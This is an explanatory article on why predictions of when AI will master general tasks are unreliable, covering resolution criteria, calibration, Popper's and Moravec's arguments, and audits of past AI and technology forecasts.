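# Why predictions of when AI will master a general task are unreliable, and how simple explanations distort technology forecasts

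## What it means to predict that AI will master a general task

People have been predicting since the 1950s when artificial intelligence (AI) will match humans at broad kinds of work, and governments, investors and laboratories now plan around such predictions. The predictions have often been wrong, some too early and others too late. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the sentence to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, dates it to 1960. On either date, the twenty years passed without the forecast coming true.

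Forecasters have also recently made the opposite error and underestimated progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school pupils. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier contests, had given it 2.3%.

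Simon's prediction was too early and the superforecasters' was too late, but his was about all human work and theirs was about one exam.

### Tasks, tests and the wording of a question

A general task, like a job, requires many abilities in varied conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers use to score AI systems. An olympiad is close to a benchmark, since people know roughly what the problems look like and performance is judged by marks.

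Test results are easy to check but also easy to misread. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, separated results that might generate hype from those that would reveal something new about mathematical ability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them, and that test problems leak into training data. AI systems can also be excellent in one domain and weak in another, so a high score on one test is weak evidence that they can do a whole job.

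Forecasters rely on tests because someone has to be able to decide whether a forecast came true. A milestone (a stated level of AI ability or use whose date someone is predicting) usually starts out vague. Writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the milestone has been reached, changes what forecasters are predicting.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament wanted a date for "advanced AI", and part of what they had in mind was that AI can program. Rose Hadshar records in a write-up with the institute that the criterion they settled on was high competency on interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of coding exercises. In an interview problem, someone has already decided what the program should do and kept it short. A working programmer also has to find out what the client wants and change a large body of old code without breaking the rest, and the criterion tests neither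 of these skills.

The same question had three more conditions. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. It had to answer questions across many fields of expertise. It also had to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. A system able to replace every programmer would therefore not count if it failed to learn the game. Narrow tests can make the predicted date earlier, while extra conditions can make it later. Sarma and colleagues suspect that narrow tests usually have the larger effect, and that this is partly why forecasting platforms give earlier dates than surveys.

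Small changes of wording matter too. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) concerns the same olympiad but requires the AI to be open-source. In one snapshot, the estimate on that platform, where the public submits forecasts, was August 2026, more than a year after the July 2025 result. Someone also has to judge the outcome. Under the rules of Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote, so forecasters are partly predicting that vote.

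The familiar names for the broadest milestones each cover several targets. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues use it to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains; other researchers mean the mental versatility of a well-educated adult, or the ability to pursue goals of one's own. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the usual term in surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same survey asked other respondents about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The two milestones sound similar, but the dates researchers predicted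 for them are decades apart.

An older definition of HLMI required only that a machine carry out most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. In a separate study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) tried to make that definition precise. The machine would have to perform 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He noted that someone interested in jobs might prefer 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and the same cost as a human worker. Two "HLMI" forecasts can differ greatly on cost alone, since AI Impacts requires the machine to be cheaper than the worker, while Muehlhauser's version allows it to cost up to 10,000 times as much. He complained that published forecasts rarely specify any of these conditions, which makes it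 hard to know whether two forecasters disagree.

### One date, three events

Even a carefully worded milestone can combine three events that happen at different times. Some system, perhaps inside one laboratory, becomes able to do the task. People then come to use it widely for that task, which economists call diffusion. At some point the effects become large enough to measure in wages, output or the balance of military power. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

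People disagree about how long the gaps last. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, although a technology can have many users well before it changes an economy. A dangerous capability can also affect society while very few people have it.

The AI Impacts questionnaire instructs respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Simon made a similar distinction. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Simon's famous prediction is about what machines will be able to do "technologically". He went on to say that "economically", people would keep an advantage in work such as handling rough physical surroundings or serving others face to face. His forecast of capability was wrong, but he did not predict that nobody would have a job.

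### A forecast as a spread of probability

Simon gave a deadline, but most forecasters now give a curve showing the probability that the milestone will have been reached by each future year. The curve rises from near zero, and the median is the year in which it crosses 50%.

AI Impacts builds its probability curve from three estimates per respondent. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The survey team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, averages the curves, and finds the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which is the date newspapers put in their headlines.

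A forecast's range matters as much as its median. Around the end of October 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of June 2033 and a range from October 2028 to June 2045. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, reports a mean date instead, and one snapshot showed 2036. A few very late guesses pull a mean later than a median, so the two sites could show different years even if their forecasters held identical beliefs. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for "advanced AI" was 2060, and their 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120. If such a system appeared in 2036, they could fairly say that their range included it.

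A single outcome, then, rarely refutes a spread. What one can check over many questions is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a forecaster calls 10% likely, about one in ten should occur. The usual score for accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. For the olympiad result, treating each group's figure as one forecast:

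Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

Specialists: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no AI had reached gold standard, the same two forecasts would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007, close to perfect. Confident misses are penalized heavily, and forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. One question still proves little about a forecaster, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, and this might have been one of those times.

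### Biased, noisy, uninformative

Forecasts can be unreliable in several ways, which call for different remedies. They are biased if their dates are consistently too early or consistently too late. They are noisy if they vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so that forecasters contradict one another, or contradict themselves when the question is reworded. They are uninformative if they are no more accurate than a simple rule such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue".

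*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the differences with a coin. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters state the chance of two heads, which is 25% for anyone who has seen neither toss. The table takes four forecasters from the paper's example and adds the average Brier score each would get. The last column gives the improvement over always saying 25%, as a share of the score that forecast would get.

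| Forecaster | Stated chance of two heads | Average stated chance | Average Brier score | Gain over the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | always 25% | 25% | 0.188 | 0 |
| Biased: believes heads come up 60% of the time | always 36% | 36% | 0.200 | −6% |
| Noisy: mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.250 | −33% |
| Informed: sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 | +33% |

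The noisy and the informed forecaster state the same numbers equally often, so we can tell which one knew something only by checking the outcomes. The forecaster who follows the rule is perfectly calibrated but adds nothing to it. Meteorologists have separate terms for these qualities. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research uses "reliability" for the agreement between forecast and observed values, which is roughly calibration, and "skill" for the gain over a reference forecast, so a forecast can be reliable without having any skill.

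In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a no-change rule or a rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Separating better information from reduced noise also helps explain why forecasts improve. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) attributes the gains of a language model trained to forecast using the Brier score mostly to better information, while noise reduction accounted for comparatively more of the gains of a model trained on a logarithmic score.

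Forecasters who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive may hold different information or, as with the rival versions of HLMI, be answering different questions, so their disagreement is not always noise. Satopää and colleagues also consider it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate bias from noise in forecasts of a single event, and the arrival of HLMI is a single event. Anyone who wants to know whether such forecasts tend to be too early or too late has to study many smaller milestones, or other technologies, and then argue that the findings apply to HLMI.

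### Two candidate explanations

One proposed cause of the errors is that people prefer simple explanations. They may judge an explanation with few causes to be better or likelier than the evidence warrants, and their forecasts can then be wrong for the same reason. Some early AI researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. If mastering one hard game requires the core of intelligence, human-level AI looks near. A simple explanation can also make progress look slow. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon, who thought in 1963 that people extend the past along a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their predictions are usually too cautious. If a preference for simplicity does cause these errors, experiments should find it even where the evidence favours a more complex explanation, and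 forecasters who reason from one cause should do worse than those who weigh several.

The other proposed cause is that people's relation to a technology changes once they start to use it. A forecaster in 2015 who asked when AI would do a programmer's job meant the job as it was in 2015. If programmers start having machines write the code and spend their days specifying and checking it, the job changes before the predicted date arrives, and a date for "automating programming" no longer refers to anything definite. On this view, the worst errors should be in forecasts of use and social effect, which depend on people's habits and institutions, and forecasts of capability on a fixed test should be much less affected.

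## Arguments that such milestones are hard to predict in principle

Both explanations attribute unreliable predictions to the way people forecast. But even a forecaster with perfect habits would do badly if nobody could know the date of a discovery in advance. Philosophers and AI researchers have given several arguments that nobody can, though some of these rule out less than they seem to.

### Predicting a discovery without making it

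The best-known argument comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the idea that social scientists can predict the course of history by finding its laws or trends, which he called historicism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps, of which three matter here:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
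2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. The same problem applies to AI forecasts if mastering a whole job requires discoveries that nobody has made yet.

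Popper found the second step convincing in itself, since we "cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. A professor could similarly warn a class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor would be right about such questions but wouldn't have shown that the exam contains any. The essay also mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it.

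Popper also published a longer proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), and credited its technique to Alan Turing. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes its conclusion that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, accepted that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. However, someone who gives AI a 30% chance of doing a programmer's job by 2035 isn't claiming certainty or describing a discovery.

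So Popper's argument rules out predicting the contents of a discovery, but not putting probabilities on its date. Those probabilities may still be poor. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. About the only clue was the problem's age, which suggested that a proof was not imminent. Suppose we assume only that 2012 fell at a random moment in the time the problem would stay open. The problem was then 153 years old, so the chance of a proof within *t* years was *t*/(153 + *t*). That gives 8% for the next 14 years and reaches 50% only in 2165.

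The proof came in November 2026 from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude. Expertise had not helped much in predicting the date. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, who had never expected to see even a weaker version proved in his lifetime. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes an older case. In the early 1920s, David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that probably all of them would live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof of a third conjecture, about a number built from the square root of 2. Mathematicians proved the third within a few years, Fermat's theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis last.

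Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses a similar approach to estimate when the missing discoveries in AI will be made. Erdil reasons that because the human brain exists, a good enough learning method must exist too. Evolution found it with at most about 10⁴⁵ arithmetic operations, a ceiling Erdil takes from physics. AI developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. Erdil assumes that the total needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between the amount already used and the ceiling, and expects the amount used to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Starting from 10³⁰, that growth covers three of the fifteen remaining powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the method by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more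 computing power. Popper's argument doesn't apply to this calculation, because it doesn't describe the method. The calculation's weakness is the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, which Erdil adopts for lack of a better way to narrow the range.

Popper had a separate objection to predicting a rate of progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can stop when the conditions behind them change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. Popper did allow conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow".

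*Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* applies the distinction to AI, arguing that climate scientists can rely on physical laws while people who predict superintelligence have only trends. The essay also reports a reply from Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that the two cases differ only in degree. Daniel points out that social and technological change is also unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet nobody concludes that we should stop planning for it. He seems right as long as the forecast is a probability. But anyone who extends a trend in AI still has to say what conditions keep it going, and a date that depends on those conditions is a conditional prediction, even if the forecaster presents it as unconditional.

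### The last missing ability

A different argument starts from what makes a task general:

1. A machine masters a general task only when it has every ability the task requires.
2. Forecasters are unsure when each ability will arrive, and may not know the full list.
3. Therefore the date depends on whichever ability comes last, and that may be one nobody has thought of.

Suppose a job requires ten abilities, and AI has an 80% chance of gaining each one by 2040. The chance that it has all ten by then is about 11% (0.8¹⁰) if they arrive independently, but 80% if they all arrive together. A forecaster who gives the right probability for each ability can therefore still be wrong about the job, because that forecast also depends on how the abilities' arrival times are related.

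The effect on dates is just as large. If each missing ability has a 6.7% chance of arriving in any given year, its median arrival is ten years away. For ten independent abilities, the median wait for the whole set is 39 years. Someone who looks at each ability separately and concludes that the whole task is ten years away will be far too early.

One unpredictable component can be enough to make the date of human-level AI unpredictable. A 2018 essay in Cato Unbound divides human-level AI into a computer about as powerful as the brain, which the author expected within a few decades if hardware kept improving, and a program to run on it, which could come "next week. Or next century. Or never." Armstrong and Sotala argue that researchers looking for the missing insights in AI are worse off than mathematicians working on the Riemann hypothesis, who at least have a clear statement of what they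 must prove.

Success is more likely if there are several ways to achieve it. With five independent routes to human-level AI, each with a 20% chance of working by 2040, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Armstrong and Sotala mention this possibility but say one would need good grounds for believing in the separate routes.

A more important reply is that abilities often share a cause. Suppose researchers have a 60% chance of finding one general method that delivers all ten abilities. If they don't find it, each ability has a 50% chance of being achieved independently. Each ability then still has an 80% chance overall (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but the chance of achieving all ten is now about 60%, almost entirely because of the general method.

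The history of the last decade supports this reply. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI systems could do. It omits answering questions, understanding a text, generating images, programming and mathematics. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had assumed in an influential 2013 economics paper that computers could do only what programmers could write explicit rules for. Developers later got many of the missing abilities from one large model, trained mostly to predict text, without writing rules for any of them. Anyone who had estimated a separate date for each ability would probably have guessed much too late.

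Erdil thinks forecasters are still making this mistake. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. He started from the roughly 20% of work that language models could affect at the time and assumed that automating 23% of that work would be profitable, which is less than 5% of all work. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better versions of 2024's AI, but expects future systems to do things that current ones cannot do at all. Nobody can check the estimate yet because the ten years are not over.

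Still, if a job requires ten abilities, an AI that gains only nine of them from a general method has not mastered the job. The successes of language models are good evidence that abilities are not independent, but much weaker evidence that the last ability will come at the same time as the others.

### Moravec's paradox

Guessing which ability AI will master last requires judging what is difficult for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that people's intuitions about this are often backwards, a claim now called Moravec's paradox. Computers could already play draughts or do intelligence tests about as well as adults, but they had nothing like a one-year-old's ability to see and move around.

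His explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people use them without noticing how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are bad at it and it feels hard. Forecasters who rank tasks by how hard the tasks feel will therefore expect machines to master them in the wrong order. The early researchers who thought that chess would reveal the core of human intellect made this mistake. Simon partly avoided it by expecting people to keep their advantage in rough physical surroundings.

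Erdil uses a version of the argument to predict that AI will reach human level first on tasks where it has plenty of data and evolution has not given people an especially efficient method. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) had treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would resist automation by language models. In March 2025, Erdil argued that for AI in general, it was a sign that a task would be easier to automate. Twenty months later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which supports Erdil's view, at least for mathematics.

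Language models have also weakened the paradox, because they can hold ordinary conversations and describe photographs, tasks that are easy for people but were very hard for machines for decades. These models learned from the huge amounts of text and pictures on the internet. Nobody has a comparable record of what hands do and feel, and the paradox has held up better for physical tasks. When Erdil wrote, robotics had no good benchmarks, and he expected the robots of the time to do very poorly on any that researchers might build.

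There may be other gaps that evolution doesn't explain. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding is not an ancient animal skill, so a likelier explanation is that developers have a clearer signal to train on in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. No program can check whether wedding guests enjoyed themselves.

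Moravec's paradox is more useful as a warning than as a forecasting method. The evidence for it consists mostly of striking cases, and people have less reason to remember the many tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or hard for both. The paradox also gives, at best, the order in which machines will master tasks, so a forecaster who was sure that theorem-proving would come before plumbing would still not have a date for either.

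### Experts without practice

Psychologists who study expertise have found that experts' judgement is trustworthy when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, and someone who predicts it for 2045 may wait decades to find out whether they were right. So a career in AI research doesn't by itself make anyone good at predicting when it will arrive.

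Armstrong and Sotala argue this using conditions from James Shanteau and from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. The table compares most of those conditions with the situation of someone predicting human-level AI.

| Expert judgement tends to be good when | Predicting human-level AI |
|---|---|
| feedback is available, preferably at once | almost none before the event |
| the task is repetitive | the event happens once |
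| the subject stays the same | methods keep changing |
| experts agree about what they are looking at | they disagree widely |
| objective analysis is possible | many rely on impressions |
| the problem splits into parts | possible, but many don't try |
| people expect some errors | yes |

Armstrong and Sotala think AI predictions clearly meet only the last condition. In their collection of past predictions, experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, which is consistent with that view.

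Experts can misjudge when even a narrow milestone with a visible trend will be reached. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. By MIRI's account, chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades. Of 43 people, one named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen gave dates between two and five years too early, and the other 29 were too late, including eleven who said 2010 or later and one who said "never". Forecasters who simply extended the trend got almost exactly the right answer.

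The chess case also shows a limit of the argument. Poor feedback is a reason to distrust an expert's gut feeling about a date, but a forecaster can use a model, or practise on questions that resolve within months. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking the problem into parts, as does MIRI, but this helps only if the forecaster also considers how the parts depend on one another. Otherwise, the forecaster will again get 11% for ten abilities that may well arrive together.

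### When many small advances add up

The success of trend extrapolation in chess suggests that progress can sometimes be predicted. Technical progress is often the sum of many small advances by different people. Nobody can predict any one of these advances, but if they are independent, those that come early tend to offset those that come late, so the total can still be predictable.

If 100 teams each have a 10% chance of making a small advance this year, the expected total is 10 advances, with a standard deviation of 3, or 30% of that total. With 10,000 such teams, the expected total is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 30, or 3%.

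Armstrong and Sotala call this kind of progress "grind" and contrast it with "insight", a new idea that changes a field. Their main example of grind is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to which thousands of engineers contributed. They suggest testing such trends by asking whether they would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, they thought, needed little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. But it also had physical limits, and *Don’t Feel Bad If You Can’t Predict the Future*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the trend starting to break down as transistors shrank towards the size of a few atoms.

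A steady trend must also track the right quantity. Many people have predicted human-level AI for the year when computers match the brain's processing power. Armstrong and Sotala reply that this works only if no new insight is necessary, a step that forecasters often leave out. According to MIRI, a forecast needs a measure that is predictable enough to extrapolate and that reliably indicates human-level AI once it reaches a known level. Chess had such a measure in playing strength, because a program that plays well enough beats the champion, but nobody has an equivalent for a programmer's or a nurse's job.

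The cancelling also depends on the advances being independent, and in AI they often aren't. Between September and late November 2026, people using AI solved hundreds of long-standing open mathematical problems, according to the Hindustan Times. The same new tools made all of these problems easier at once, so averaging over many problems would not have helped anyone predict how many would be solved that year.

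## The record of past predictions about AI and other technologies

Many old predictions of when AI would reach a milestone look bad now, as these arguments suggest they should. It is harder to say how bad they are, partly because the best-known study of them contained a mistake that went uncorrected for about four years.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from publications since 1950 for the institute now called MIRI. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI.

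Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year so that he could compare them. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. He didn't adjust the date if someone predicted superintelligence or something short of human level. This required some guesswork. For example, "within thirty years" could be a deadline or a range, and he would record a date fifteen years earlier if he read it as a range.

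Predicted dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart, but many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). Armstrong and Sotala discuss the cynical explanation that researchers choose such a date because it is close enough to make their work look relevant but too far off to embarrass them during their careers. They also found little support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

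Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and these showed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. This is weak evidence, though, because a prediction could have failed by then only if its date had passed. A forecast made in 1990 for 2050 could not be in the failed group, however bad it was.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts predict similar dates for AI, rests on an error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had not compared experts with non-experts. Their spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It had columns for how each person had reached their date, and they had apparently read the one marked "expert authority" as a list of experts. That label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts'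 opinions. As a result, Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were in both groups.

Grace did not have time to redo the analysis with a proper list of experts. The closest substitute is a rough sorting of the predictors by field. The medians in the table come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover predictions made since 2000. The percentages are Armstrong's, and Grace published them with her correction.

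| Group | Median date | 10–25 years ahead | 75 years or more ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a lot, but the samples are tiny. The medians for futurists and for "others" are based on six people each. People working on AGI may give earlier dates because they know more, or because optimists are more likely to work on AGI. The table doesn't show which. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead appears in every group except "others".

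Sotala (2016), in a post under the same title, accepted the correction but argued that experts still look like poor predictors because they disagree widely, many of their predictions have failed, and psychologists would expect them to do badly at this kind of task. The disagreement proves that many of the individual dates are wrong, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that the whole spread of dates could still be informative even if most of them are far off.

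### Was AI always over-hyped?

People often argue that AI researchers have promised human-level AI for seventy years, so nobody should believe them now. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) tested this argument against histories of the field and the forecasts he had traced. The table lists the main forecasts by Simon, the mathematician I. J. Good, and Marvin Minsky, who was also a founder of AI research.

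| Forecaster and year | Wording | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | within ten years a computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 |
| Good, 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" in "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972–1989 |
| Simon, 1960 | machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| Good, 1962 | machines tackling the hardest problems of science: "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 |
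| Minsky, 1967 | within a generation, "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | about the 1990s |
| Good, 1970 | an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at all intellectual work, "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984–2004 |

All of these predictions were too early. Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late. In 1962 Good expected the decisive machine in 16 years, which would have been 1978, but in 1970 he expected it in 24 years, which would have been 1994. Both guesses fall inside the 16-to-25-year range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular.

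But Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how much hype there was. Simon's twenty-year forecast came with its economic caveat, and the most extravagant prediction of the period may not be genuine. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article was by Brad Darrach, a journalist whom Armstrong and Sotala later counted among their "experts". Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot travelling down hallways, although a researcher who spent time with him said nobody had demonstrated this for him.

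Other researchers were more cautious than Simon, Minsky and Good, even during what Muehlhauser considers the peak of AI hype, from 1956 to 1973. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50.

The optimists also failed to persuade some well-informed outsiders. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky suggested that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that computer.) He was willing to bet that it could eventually read handwriting faster than a human. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would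 live that long. Claude Shannon, who was also there, thought recognising patterns or translating languages might require a different kind of computer.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility for the next couple of decades. A second wave of excitement came in the early 1980s, but it was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One, which configured customers' computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In 1984, senior researchers were already warning colleagues about inflated expectations. A later version of the collection of dated predictions contains only three from 1971 to 1992.

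The record therefore supports the claim that several founders of the field were badly over-optimistic for about fifteen years, which is narrower than the popular claim. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives some statistical support for treating this period as unusual. The median prediction in the whole collection put AI 30 years away, and all six predictions from before 1980 put it closer than that. The probability of all six falling below the median by chance is about 1.6% (0.5⁶).

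### Confident denials

People who said that something was impossible or very distant have a poor record too. The usual example in AI is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he dismissed the chess programs of his day, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program called Mac Hack. Dreyfus maintained that he had described existing programs, not predicted what later ones would do. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he decided that Dreyfus had been largely right about the AI methods of the 1960s. When Dreyfus wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", he often meant a computer programmed with those methods.

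In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

Flight is an older example. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, quotes a 1903 New York Times prediction that a working flying machine might take "from one million to ten million years". The Wright brothers flew about two months later. Even Wilbur Wright, who was working on the problem himself, had predicted in 1901 that powered flight would take a thousand years.

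A person can be right that the known methods will fail and still be wrong about the date, because somebody may find another method. This is Popper's problem again, and it affects pessimists as much as optimists. To learn whether pessimistic or optimistic errors are more common, someone has to grade whole sets of forecasts, including the dull ones, rather than a few striking cases.

### Grading technology forecasts in bulk

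In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight judges graded the list. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) grades a more varied collection. Mullins, who worked on that study, later did the same for longer-range forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the most favourable results, for forecasts about 2020 taken from five works of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel.

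| Audit | Sample | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | the judges' average grade was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized" | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | the event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts at least ten years ahead, on technology, population, the economy and other subjects | same as Fye and colleagues | 35% |
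| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, predicted for 2020 | the system was fully tested, on sale or in use anywhere in the world, with partial credit | 76% |

Fye and Mullins count a forecast as close if it missed by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for an event in 2000 counts as close if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

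A success rate is hard to interpret unless we know how confident the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on their list. It's not entirely clear what they meant, but they also made a second list of less likely innovations, on which they would bet at odds of up to five to one. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers from these odds that they gave everything on the main list more than an 83% chance. If they gave each innovation 90% and 45% of them happened, their Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one 50%.

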